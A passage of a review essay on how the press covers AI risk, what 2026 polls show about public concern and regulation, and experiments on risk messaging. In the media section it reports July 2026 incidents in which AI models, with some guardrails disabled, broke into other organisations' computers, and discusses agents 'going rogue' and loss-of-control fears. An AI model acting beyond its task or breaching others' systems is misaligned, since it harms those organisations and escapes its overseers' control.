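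Allaham and colleagues conclude that the press was more concerned with harms people could already see than with warnings about superintelligence. That seems right up to October 2024, but their data end well before July 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and before the warnings of that September.

### How much of the risk articles explain

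An article can mention a risk without explaining how it would come about. In *To Know Enough to Ask the Questions*, written for a master's degree at Victoria University of Wellington, Betts coded 246 New Zealand articles from 2025 against the MIT list and compiled a separate list of benefits. Betts also graded how fully each reference to a risk explained it.

In 42.6 percent of references, the journalist named the risk and assumed that readers knew what it was. In another 28.7 percent, the journalist said what the risk was but not how or why it arises. The journalist explained the mechanism in the remaining 28.7 percent. New Zealand readers therefore had no mechanism to question in about seven in ten references.

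Most articles mentioned both benefits and risks, but more mentioned benefits than risks, and the tone was more often positive. Articles often mentioned failures of governance and job losses. Betts also looked for trade-offs, meaning a benefit and a related risk in the same article. Articles that praised AI for empowering users often mentioned misuse too, but articles about personalised services rarely mentioned manipulation. This is a gap because the information a system needs to suit someone's tastes is also enough to influence them.

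### Whom journalists quote

In 2018, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford published an early study of British coverage, titled *An industry-led debate*. Several later studies reached similar conclusions. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, concluded that Canadian news overlooked critical voices. Nielsen (2024), then the institute's director, reviewed the research and found that journalists often took industry claims about present and future AI at face value.

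*Automating essential work* (2026) examines news about the recycling industry. Technology executives appear as sources only once the coverage turns to AI. Workers are almost entirely absent, and no article quotes a recycling sorter, although sorting is the job the machines are meant to take over. Leaving sorters out repeats the mistake scientists made with the Cumbrian farmers, since sorters probably know things about waste that a robot's manufacturer doesn't.

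When outsiders do appear, journalists may give them a fixed role. Hanna Barakat analysed the New York Times's coverage of AI in *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence*, for Tech Policy Press. Academics and civil society groups appeared less often than companies, and the newspaper typically cast them as critics or sceptics whatever they had said. Barakat also describes stories built around heroes and villains, such as Anthropic against OpenAI or the United States against China. Readers learn little about the risk from such stories.

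However, industry-led coverage has changed since 2018. Many of the most alarming statements of 2026 came from people who worked at AI companies or had just left them. A newsroom that depends on industry sources can now produce frightening coverage as easily as promotional coverage, with as little outside checking.

### Why technical risk is hard to report

After the content analysis, Betts interviewed eight journalists who had reported on high-risk uses of AI. Eight people in one small country cannot represent the profession, but their answers help explain the counts from that analysis.

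Most of the journalists wrote about AI only when it came up on their usual beat, such as health or politics, and they covered it the same way as any other topic. They tried to keep technical material short and explained how the AI worked only where the story required it. Some argued that a reporter needn't understand AI in depth, because a generalist relies on experts and only has to get the published article right. But journalists who knew more about AI recognised more risks and raised issues that their sources had left out. I side with the better-informed journalists, because a source with something to sell has no reason to bring up questions that would hurt the sale.

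Academics were the easiest sources to reach and often the most useful. They suggested stories, supplied context and pointed out risks reporters had missed. Companies and government agencies chose what to reveal. Reporters had to file official information requests to get data on the government's use of AI, and private companies had no duty to disclose anything.

Most of the journalists told Betts they distrusted sources outside universities, yet some had published figures from such sources without checking them. One had reported a company's claim that its model was 92 percent accurate and said, "I had no reason not to believe them." Another regretted a story about a government model after someone pointed out how small the test sample was. Betts thinks a lack of time and resources may explain this.

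Accuracy figures are an example of findings that need to be reported with their conditions. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 benefit claims are fraudulent. A program that approves every claim is right 980 times, so its maker can truthfully advertise 98 percent accuracy even though the program catches no fraud. A reporter has to know to ask how many fraudulent claims the program caught and how many honest people it accused. The answers take a paragraph to explain, so they are harder to fit in a headline than the accuracy figure.

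Climate reporters can check a claim against the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarise what scientists agree on. Betts found that AI reporters use no equivalent. The *International AI Safety Report* comes closest, but none of the eight mentioned it. It also covers only general-purpose AI, so it would be little help to a reporter writing about a hospital's scan-reading software.

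Barakat found that the New York Times often linked to an older article instead of defining a term such as "large language model", and that the older article didn't define it clearly either. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee has argued that competition discourages in-depth work, because shallow or sensational stories cost less to produce and often attract more readers. SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* describes coverage that follows each new model or study, which means companies largely set the schedule on which reporters must explain them.

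### One explainer from September 2026

On 14 September 2026 the Associated Press, whose stories run in many other outlets, published an explainer titled *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026). The article takes a few minutes to read and covers the Anthropic chief executive's call for slower development, a researcher's resignation, the break-ins of July and seventy years of earlier warnings.

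Much of Veiga's article is good. Veiga distinguishes catastrophe through loss of control from catastrophe through misuse, and writes that "no one knows" how reasonable the fears are and that experts have no consensus on likelihood or timing. The article also cites the international report's finding that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control.

The article defines artificial general intelligence as AI that does most kinds of mental work at least as well as people do, though Veiga warns that the term is loose. By the article's definition, an AI agent "goes rogue" when it takes action beyond the task it was asked to perform. This is too broad to be very useful, because it covers both an agent that breaks into another company's servers and one that tidies a folder without being asked. The article does not define "superintelligence" or "agent", or explain what it would mean for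 a swarm of agents to "take over the internet".

Veiga moves from the July break-ins to the fear that more capable AI could subjugate humanity, and lists ways it might do so, such as disrupting food supplies. The largest omission is an explanation of why pursuing an ordinary goal might lead a system to do this. Two sentences on instrumental convergence would have filled that gap. Veiga notes that people had disabled some guardrails before the break-ins but doesn't say which ones, so readers can't judge how relevant the incidents are to normal use.

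The article also gives one researcher's estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, without comparing it to the much larger surveys of AI researchers. It quotes no living scientist who is independent of the companies, and no named sceptic. The proposed remedies are better testing, a slowdown and talks between the United States and China, but the article doesn't discuss what any of them would cost.

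Headlines changed the emphasis further. The Associated Press wrote of warnings that "revive a long-running debate". PBS ran the same article as *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026), which leaves out the debate and adds "dire". The summary of *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), published three days later, cites people in the industry as saying that AI "could exterminate humanity within the decade". It gives a time frame but no probability, so readers cannot tell whether the claim is a forecast or, for example, a 10 percent chance.

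### Does coverage swing between utopia and doom?

Critics often say that the news presents only two futures, one in which AI saves everyone and one in which it kills everyone. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, an opinion piece whose author also wrote *The Techlash*, makes this criticism and adds that coverage of doom has far outweighed coverage of utopia. Its examples include Time's June 2023 cover, "THE END OF HUMANITY", and an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13 percent were about helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI.

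The larger counts of articles do not support the charge of hype for coverage as a whole. Existential risk appeared in about 7 percent of the articles that reported any harm, and New Zealand's coverage in 2025 was more positive than negative. Research described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* examined newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. It found that reporting was more critical than the charge suggests. A recurring theme was "open-ended technological inevitability", the view that AI is coming whatever anyone does. That view predicts neither utopia nor doom, but it may discourage readers from asking whether to build AI.

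Piper and Pearman (2026) give another reason for doubt in *The Many Morals of AI*. They used language models to infer the lesson, or "moral", of 8,924 articles about AI in 12 English-language outlets from North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles drew cautionary lessons more often than the others, but North American news was also more negative in 4,000 articles that were mainly about other subjects. The North American outlets were less negative about AI than about the rest of the news, with about 33 percent of their AI articles negative, compared with 41 percent of their other articles.

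When Piper and Pearman adjusted for negative tone, the gap in cautionary lessons between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. The adjustment may overcorrect, because a warning about AI itself makes an article's tone more negative. Their sample also ends in September 2024.

Both sides may be partly right. Content analysis counts every article equally, however many people read it. Freethink reports that a Guardian writer said a piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios, and that an essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. Stories of doom could therefore be a small share of what newspapers publish but a much larger share of what people read. The findings also depend on when the articles appeared. Felix Simon, a researcher whom SAN cites,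 described a cycle in which extreme hopes and fears come first and more careful reporting follows after some months, and critics who collected headlines in spring 2023 did so during the first stage.

These studies cannot establish what happened in autumn 2026, because the research lags the news by years. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek et al., 2026), for example, analyses 208 American newspaper articles from the year before generative AI took off.

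### Who pays for AI reporting

If reporters lack the time and knowledge to cover AI, one remedy is to pay for training and reporting time. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, an American nonprofit, runs a one-year fellowship. According to its *Fellowship* page, fellows spend three months learning about AI and journalism and then nine months in a newsroom. Hosts have included Time, CBS News and MIT Technology Review.

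In October 2026 Tarbell announced that it would also give newsrooms at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Roush (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* that the money can pay for whole reporting teams. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that the first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast from the American public broadcaster NPR.

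The Pulitzer Center, another journalism nonprofit, focuses on the present harms of AI. It gives each of its fellows up to $25,000 for a ten-month investigation and runs courses for reporters and editors on any beat. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, it accuses large technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of promoting "extinction narratives".

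AI companies fund journalism. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised $5 million, plus $3 million in credits for its technology, to the American Journalism Project, which supports local newsrooms. OpenAI (2026) also announced a programme with two American journalism schools.

The main objection is that funders shape coverage. Tarbell's money comes mostly from people who worry about advanced AI. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in donations. Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also funds AI safety work, gave 89 percent of that, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, gave about 1 percent.

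That 1 percent caused a dispute in 2025. A Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it, and the Future of Life Institute appeared in the story. According to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting. Tarbell replied that it strictly separates its funding from its fellows' work and never directs assignments or angles. People familiar with the arrangements at three host companies said that the newsrooms' editors supervise the fellows.

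Such a firewall can stop a donor from changing a story, but it does not affect who gets the job. The commentator Stephen Downes points out that Tarbell has already exercised influence by choosing the fellows. Money also affects which subjects get a reporter. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* argues that funding amplifies the fellows' coverage, and notes that NBC News was laying off staff at the time. Tarbell's own recruitment notice, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, says that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals", which is closer to a campaigner's aim than a reporter's.

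None of this shows that the fellows' stories are slanted. Tani thinks editors should hesitate before taking such money, but he also credits the fellows with real scoops, some positive about AI and some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Researchers could test the objection by comparing the risks covered and the people quoted in fellows' articles with those in articles by colleagues on the same desk, but the content analyses so far have not done this. Readers can take the funding into account if newsrooms disclose it, but NBC added its disclosure only after OpenAI complained.

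## What surveys show about public knowledge and concern

### The warnings of September 2026

Research on news coverage ends well before autumn 2026, but pollsters were interviewing people within days of that autumn's warnings. On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, after three years of doing research there and at OpenAI. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports his complaint that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

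Coxon told Axios that he had left before any of his shares in Anthropic vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's value. That removes one common reason for doubting a warning from inside an AI company. The warning could still be wrong, since people can give up a lot of money for a mistaken belief.

Other warnings soon followed, including a colleague's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years and calls from company chiefs for slower development. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in a headline in *AISN #81*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that AI risk "soars in public salience". They describe a surge of attention, which is not yet salience, because people can read and share a frightening post and still vote on the price of food.

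### What the polls found

Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, in which 69 percent of American adults said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers an Economist/YouGov poll whose dates overlapped with that one. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports on interviews that the polling centre AP-NORC conducted a week later. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September. The latest of the five is *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project.

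| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September, 1,277 adults | AI's present impact on society | Negative 39, positive 11 |
| Same poll | Slowing AI development | Good 55, bad 13 |
| Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September | Whether AI risks are "very serious" | Democrats 53, Independents 45, Republicans 29 |
| AP-NORC, from Labow, 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Pace of AI development in the US | Too quick 64, too slow 8 |
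| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very 38, somewhat 35, little or none 25 |
| Same poll | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | Support 86, oppose 9 |
| Navigator Research, early October | Regulation of AI | More 66, less 12 |
| Same poll | Five issues for the president and Congress to focus on | AI among the five 21 |

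The AP-NORC poll has the strongest method of the five, judging by what the pollsters disclose. It has the largest stated sample, and it draws on a panel that NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, recruits at random instead of relying on volunteers.

In these polls, many more Americans want AI to slow down than speed up, but the size of the majority varies. Quinnipiac gave people four options for what AI companies should do, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. That makes 77 percent for slowing or stopping, compared with the 55 percent who told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing would be good. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), that Americans want "to slow development but not stop it", fits the Quinnipiac split.

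In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 percent of respondents gave a negative answer about AI's impact on society, the "new high" in the Reuters headline, while half gave neither a positive nor a negative answer. A month later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that a majority held a negative view. Opinion may have shifted in that month, or the second poll may have left fewer people undecided.

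### Did the rise begin before September?

Only repeated questions can answer this, and they give different answers for concern, for regulation and for salience.

According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 percent of the 1,770 American adults YouGov polled for Yahoo News in October 2025 thought it "somewhat" or "very" likely that AI would destroy humanity. Sixty-three percent thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control.

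The share of people who think AI is developing too quickly also hardly changed in September. It was 59 percent in a January Fox News poll, reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 63 percent in late July, according to YouGov's *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons*. AP-NORC found 64 percent nearly three weeks after Coxon's post. Because the pollsters and their panels differ, the figures could hide a small rise or suggest one that didn't happen, but a large shift would probably have shown up.

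Two pollsters repeated earlier questions. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who saw AI as having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September. The September figure alone has a margin of error of 3 points in either direction, so chance could account for the whole rise. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March 2026. Its release that month, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, had reported that a growing number of Americans saw more harm than good even as more of them used AI.

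The Economist/YouGov report, by contrast, describes concerns as "rising quickly". YouGov may have asked about a view that did change, such as how serious people think the risks are, while their overall opinion of AI stayed the same.

The most careful measurement from before September is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which compares a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March with one of 1,320 adults in June and July. Because 1,241 people answered both surveys, the researchers could check whether individuals had changed their minds. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years went from 41.9 to 39.5 percent, and the share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65.4 to 67.9 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. But opposition to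 new data centers in people's own area rose from 48.9 to 60.6 percent, far more than chance would explain.

Support for regulation may have grown slowly. Navigator found 66 percent support in October, six points higher than in December 2025. It has no reading from the months between, so the increase could have come before or after the September warnings.

### Concern and salience

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which works on public communication about AI, surveyed people in five countries and found that AI ranked low among the issues they cared about. AI was also a low priority in American polls that year. SmarterArticles reports that most Americans told YouGov in October that AI was likely to destroy humanity. In December, however, only 7 percent put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on.

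Several explanations are possible. People may have thought the danger was far off, or doubted that politicians could do anything about it. Some may also have answered the question about extinction without having thought about it before.

The share of people who put AI in their top five issues in the Navigator ranking then rose faster than any measure of concern, to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in early October. No other issue on the list grew as much that year. AI drew level with crime and taxes, which are regular campaign issues, but remained far behind inflation and the cost of living (61 percent), jobs and the economy (44 percent) and healthcare (41 percent). The question also sets a low bar, because a person who picks AI may care more about the other four issues they picked.

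The rise in salience began before September and then sped up. In 2026, salience rose more than concern did, as people who had long been worried about AI began to see it as an issue for the government. Campaigners usually worry about the opposite, that they will raise concern without raising salience.

It is less clear which risk moved voters. Opposition to data centers had surged by July, while general opinion of AI had not changed. RealClearPolling describes a poll from early 2026 in which more people named electricity costs as their biggest concern than named job losses, so a voter who puts AI in the top five may be thinking of power bills. Candidates also had a reason to talk about data centers and jobs in the months before the November elections. The jump after August is consistent with Coxon and others having caused it, but we cannot tell from the ranking alone how much was due to their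 warnings and how much to everything else voters were hearing.

Navigator also asked people to choose their two greatest concerns about AI. The most common choice, at 44 percent, was "safety and security", which grouped scams and cyberattacks with dangerous weapons and "AI threatening humanity". The 44 percent figure therefore doesn't distinguish people worried about scams from people worried about extinction.

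### How wording changes the answer

The Quinnipiac poll contains two estimates of how many Americans fear that AI will escape human control and harm them, both from the same interviews.

Its headline finding is that 73 percent of respondents are very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The wording makes agreement easy. Something that "could potentially" happen may be very unlikely, and a person who puts the chance at 1 percent can still be very concerned, just as homeowners insure against fires they don't expect. AI could also threaten human survival without ending it. And the question covers any way AI could become a threat, including misuse as well as loss of control.

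Quinnipiac then asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose AI agents.

A campaigner could accurately say that nearly three quarters of Americans worry about AI and human survival, and a sceptic could accurately say that only a third are mainly worried about AI agents. The second figure comes from a question that made people rank two fears, so the other two thirds may still worry about autonomous AI. The 73 percent who worry about human survival may not all fear a loss of control.

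Asking about likelihood instead of concern produces a third number, the 53 percent in the 2025 YouGov poll. This doesn't necessarily mean that most Americans expected AI to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles points out that 85 percent of people in the same survey who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People can find chatbots helpful and still expect AI to destroy humanity, but the combination suggests that many choose "somewhat likely" to mean "I wouldn't rule it out". The question also set no time limit, so respondents could have been thinking of the distant future.

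### Who worries, and where

The political divide is new. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 percent of liberals in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 percent. The founders of the Existential Risk Observatory once listed political polarization among the effects people feared from raising awareness, and it has begun on this question.

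Control of the White House may partly explain the split. Voters tend to worry more about things the other party is in charge of, and a Democratic president was responsible for AI policy in 2023 and a Republican one in 2026. News coverage does not obviously explain the split, since right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones up to October 2024.

Many Republicans are also concerned about AI. In an AP-NORC poll, 54 percent of them said it is developing too quickly, compared with 76 percent of Democrats, and 61 percent of Republicans told Navigator that they want more regulation. Similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, but they disagreed more about protecting the environment and competing with other countries. Neither party has yet established a reputation for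 handling AI well, and 39 percent of adults trust neither to do so.

Women are more uneasy about AI than men. In the Navigator poll, 45 percent of women were more anxious than hopeful and 21 percent were more hopeful. Men split almost evenly, with 34 percent more anxious and 35 percent more hopeful. The gap was wider among parents, with 46 percent of mothers and 29 percent of fathers more anxious than hopeful.

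Navigator's closest measure to income is "economic anxiety", which covers anyone who is uneasy about their own finances or negative about the American economy. In that group, 49 percent were more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 29 percent of economically confident people. The measure reflects mood rather than income, so a well-paid lawyer who dislikes the state of the economy would count as anxious. Some people may also be pessimistic about most things, including AI and the economy.

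Among frequent users of AI, 40 percent are more hopeful than anxious and 26 percent are more anxious than hopeful. Among people who use it rarely or never, 11 percent are more hopeful and 58 percent are more anxious. The gap may exist because people who fear AI avoid it, which is at least as likely as the conclusion companies might draw, that using AI reduces fear. Even among frequent users, 62 percent want more regulation.

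Concern about AI varies widely between countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with only 16 percent in South Korea. Americans were among the most worried of those surveyed, so American polls are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. Concern seems to have risen in Britain in September 2026, judging by the title of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

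### Experts and the public

Pew also made the most direct comparison between experts and the public by asking both groups the same questions in 2024. Among AI experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Public optimism was similar in Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, in which 18 percent expected a positive effect over the next ten years.

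AI researchers and the public also seem far apart on extinction, though nobody has asked them the same question. In 2023, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5 percent. In 2025, 53 percent of Americans called extinction "likely", a word few people would use for a 5 percent chance. Part of this gap arises because researchers had to write down a number, while the public chose from a list of phrases.

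AI researchers and the public are much closer on what to do. By September 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, about the same as the 55 percent of the public who told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing down would be good. People can support the same precaution for different reasons. A researcher may want to protect great future benefits from a small chance of disaster, while a warehouse worker may see few benefits and a likely job loss.

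Experts have some claim to know better than the public how AI works and what it may soon be able to do, but less claim to know whether its effects will be good for other people. AI researchers chose this career and many earn very well, so they are an unusual group to ask whether AI will improve ordinary people's lives.

### What people know

Most surveys measure knowledge indirectly, by asking people how much they have heard about AI or how often they use it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 76 percent said they had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI. That was no higher than in the spring, which also suggests that attention was not growing before the events of July and September. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63 percent of Americans had used AI but only 23 percent used it regularly.

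Both measures are a poor guide to whether people understand the risks. Someone can use a chatbot every day without knowing why a system might resist being switched off, and people who have heard "a great deal" about AI may have read only headlines that don't explain how the risks could arise. Most of the AI experts whom Field surveyed were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, and the public is unlikely to know more about it. To learn whether people have an informed view of loss of control, a pollster would have to ask them what the term means, how loss of control could happen and what experts disagree on.

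### Is a majority for regulation an informed one?

Annenberg's data give good reason to doubt that opinions on AI regulation are always well informed. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 47 percent had heard little or nothing about it, yet 71 percent said the government had done too little to regulate it and only 2 percent were not sure. Some of them must have judged AI regulation after hearing little or nothing about AI.

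More people were unsure when the question was more specific. In the spring survey, only 1 percent of the whole sample was unsure whether the government had done too much or too little. When Annenberg asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 33 percent were unsure. The layout of the two questions may explain some of that difference. But choosing between federal and state leadership is one of the simpler decisions in AI policy, and many more people would probably be unsure which models should need a licence.

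"More regulation" also means different things to different people. A parent may want age checks on chatbots, an illustrator may want companies to pay for the pictures they train on, and someone near a data center may want lower electricity bills. All three can answer "more" without agreeing on any part of a bill. They can also answer without considering any tradeoff. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards is better because it includes one, slower development, and 86 percent still said yes.

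A strong reply to all this is that voters can set goals without technical knowledge. Airline passengers can demand very safe aircraft without knowing how a wing works. They decide how much risk is acceptable, and engineers and regulators work out how to stay within that limit. On this view, someone who has never heard of instrumental convergence is still entitled to say that companies shouldn't risk other people's lives, and expertise in machine learning doesn't entitle anyone to a greater say on that question.

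Much of the public seems to want this division of labour. When Navigator asked people to pick the three groups they most trusted to regulate AI, 48 percent included independent experts from outside government and the industry, the most popular choice, while 21 percent included AI companies. The goals also look reasonably stable. Annenberg found a correlation of 0.64 between what the same people expected of AI in the spring and in the summer, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers and 0 no relation.

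The reply works best when a question is about values. Reuters/Ipsos asked whether it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly or to keep a lead over other countries, and 73 percent chose safety, while 23 percent chose the lead. People can answer that without technical knowledge. But choosing a policy to match requires knowing some facts, such as whether rival countries would also slow down and whether anyone could check that they had. Passengers can also judge regulators by decades of accident records. No such record exists for a loss of control over AI, so voters would find it much harder to notice that the experts they trusted had failed.

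Campaigners quote these majorities in meetings with lawmakers. A lawmaker who hears that 66 percent of Americans want more regulation learns something about what voters want, but almost nothing about whether those voters would support a particular bill or keep supporting it after opponents described its drawbacks.

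## What experiments show about messages to the public

### What random assignment adds to a survey

Most voters want AI regulation, but campaigners still don't know what to tell them. Polls are little help because they can't show whether reading about extinction makes people worried or worried people are more likely to read about it.

Random assignment deals with this problem. Researchers let chance decide who reads which text, so the groups are alike on average in age, politics, existing worries and everything else, including things nobody measured. If the groups then answer differently by more than chance would explain, the texts caused the difference. A control group, which reads nothing or something irrelevant, shows how people answer without the texts. Many researchers also preregister their experiments, publishing their hypotheses before collecting data so that they can't search for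 a favorable result afterwards.

The setting is still artificial, because researchers pay people to read texts they might otherwise scroll past, and usually question them a few minutes later. An experiment can also show that a message persuades people without showing that it is true.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of existential-risk campaigns believe talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. The editors of *Nature* wrote in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this claim. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru saw such warnings as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies.

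*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the claim as a formal argument. In this version, talk of existential risk attracts hype and investment, and lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation. It also helps companies steer public debate towards the future and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. All of this could happen even if the public remained just as worried about deepfakes.

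People often claim that worrying about an AI apocalypse leaves the public less concerned about bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three preregistered online experiments. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

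Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about the existential risks of AI, another about its immediate risks, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. If the distraction claim is right, reading about extinction should lower people's ratings of present harms. The table shows how the existential headlines affected the ratings.

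| What readers rated | Experiment and scale | Change in points | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
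| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly no |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction accounts for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69, so three or four would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Of the seven results for present harms, six are increases, although only one of those is significant. The seventh, the fall of 0.42 points in May, is the paper's best evidence for distraction. The fall was more likely due to chance, because the same rating rose slightly in a larger experiment in June. Distraction is still believable, since a biased hiring program could well seem less important to someone who has just read about extinction.

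The impact question looks unreliable because participants in June rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks, although human extinction would be far worse than any amount of misinformation. Many probably used the scale to indicate that each outcome would be serious, without comparing it with the others.

Participants also didn't have to choose between risks when rating them. They could give both extinction and deepfakes 8 out of 10, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and child sexual abuse material. Survey experiments on the public can't test whether policymakers are distracted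 in this way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation.

Swoboda and colleagues examine one of the institutional claims, the one about money. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that warnings of extinction had caused this. The success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the warnings more simply. Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but readers can check this argument for themselves. A researcher could test the claim about politicians by counting hearings, grants and bills on present harms before and after a wave of existential warnings.

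Some readers thought the experiments had settled whether discussing long-term AI risks distracts from present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of attention to present ones.

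### One victim or many

A photograph of one hungry child raises more money for charities than a figure for the number of hungry children, a pattern psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. Tabi Ward and colleagues tested whether it also applies to AI. They wrote short stories about risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and the other describing the scale of the problem in statistics. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and reported their concern about AI risks before and after.

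Concern rose after every story, but significantly more after those about one victim, which participants also rated as more vivid. The researchers ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, and found that vividness explained the larger rise in concern.

This explanation is plausible but less well supported than the main finding. The researchers controlled whether a story had a victim, but not how vivid each reader found it. Readers might have called a story vivid because it had already alarmed them. Separating the effect of vividness from the effect of having a victim would require comparing dull stories about victims with vivid presentations of statistics.

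The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was also the only story set in a hypothetical future rather than taken from a news report. Existential risks have no victims yet, so a campaigner who follows this result has to write about a fictional one.

*The As-If Machine* makes the reader the main character. In the two preregistered experiments that *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports, people wrote stories with an AI system about how their own lives would go under different policies. Neither experiment was about AI risk. One concerned science funding, with 1,007 participants, and the other concerned the cybersecurity of satellites, with 894. Compared with reading an expert's short account of the same topic, writing the story made the risk feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. (A standard deviation is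 a measure of how widely people's answers spread.)

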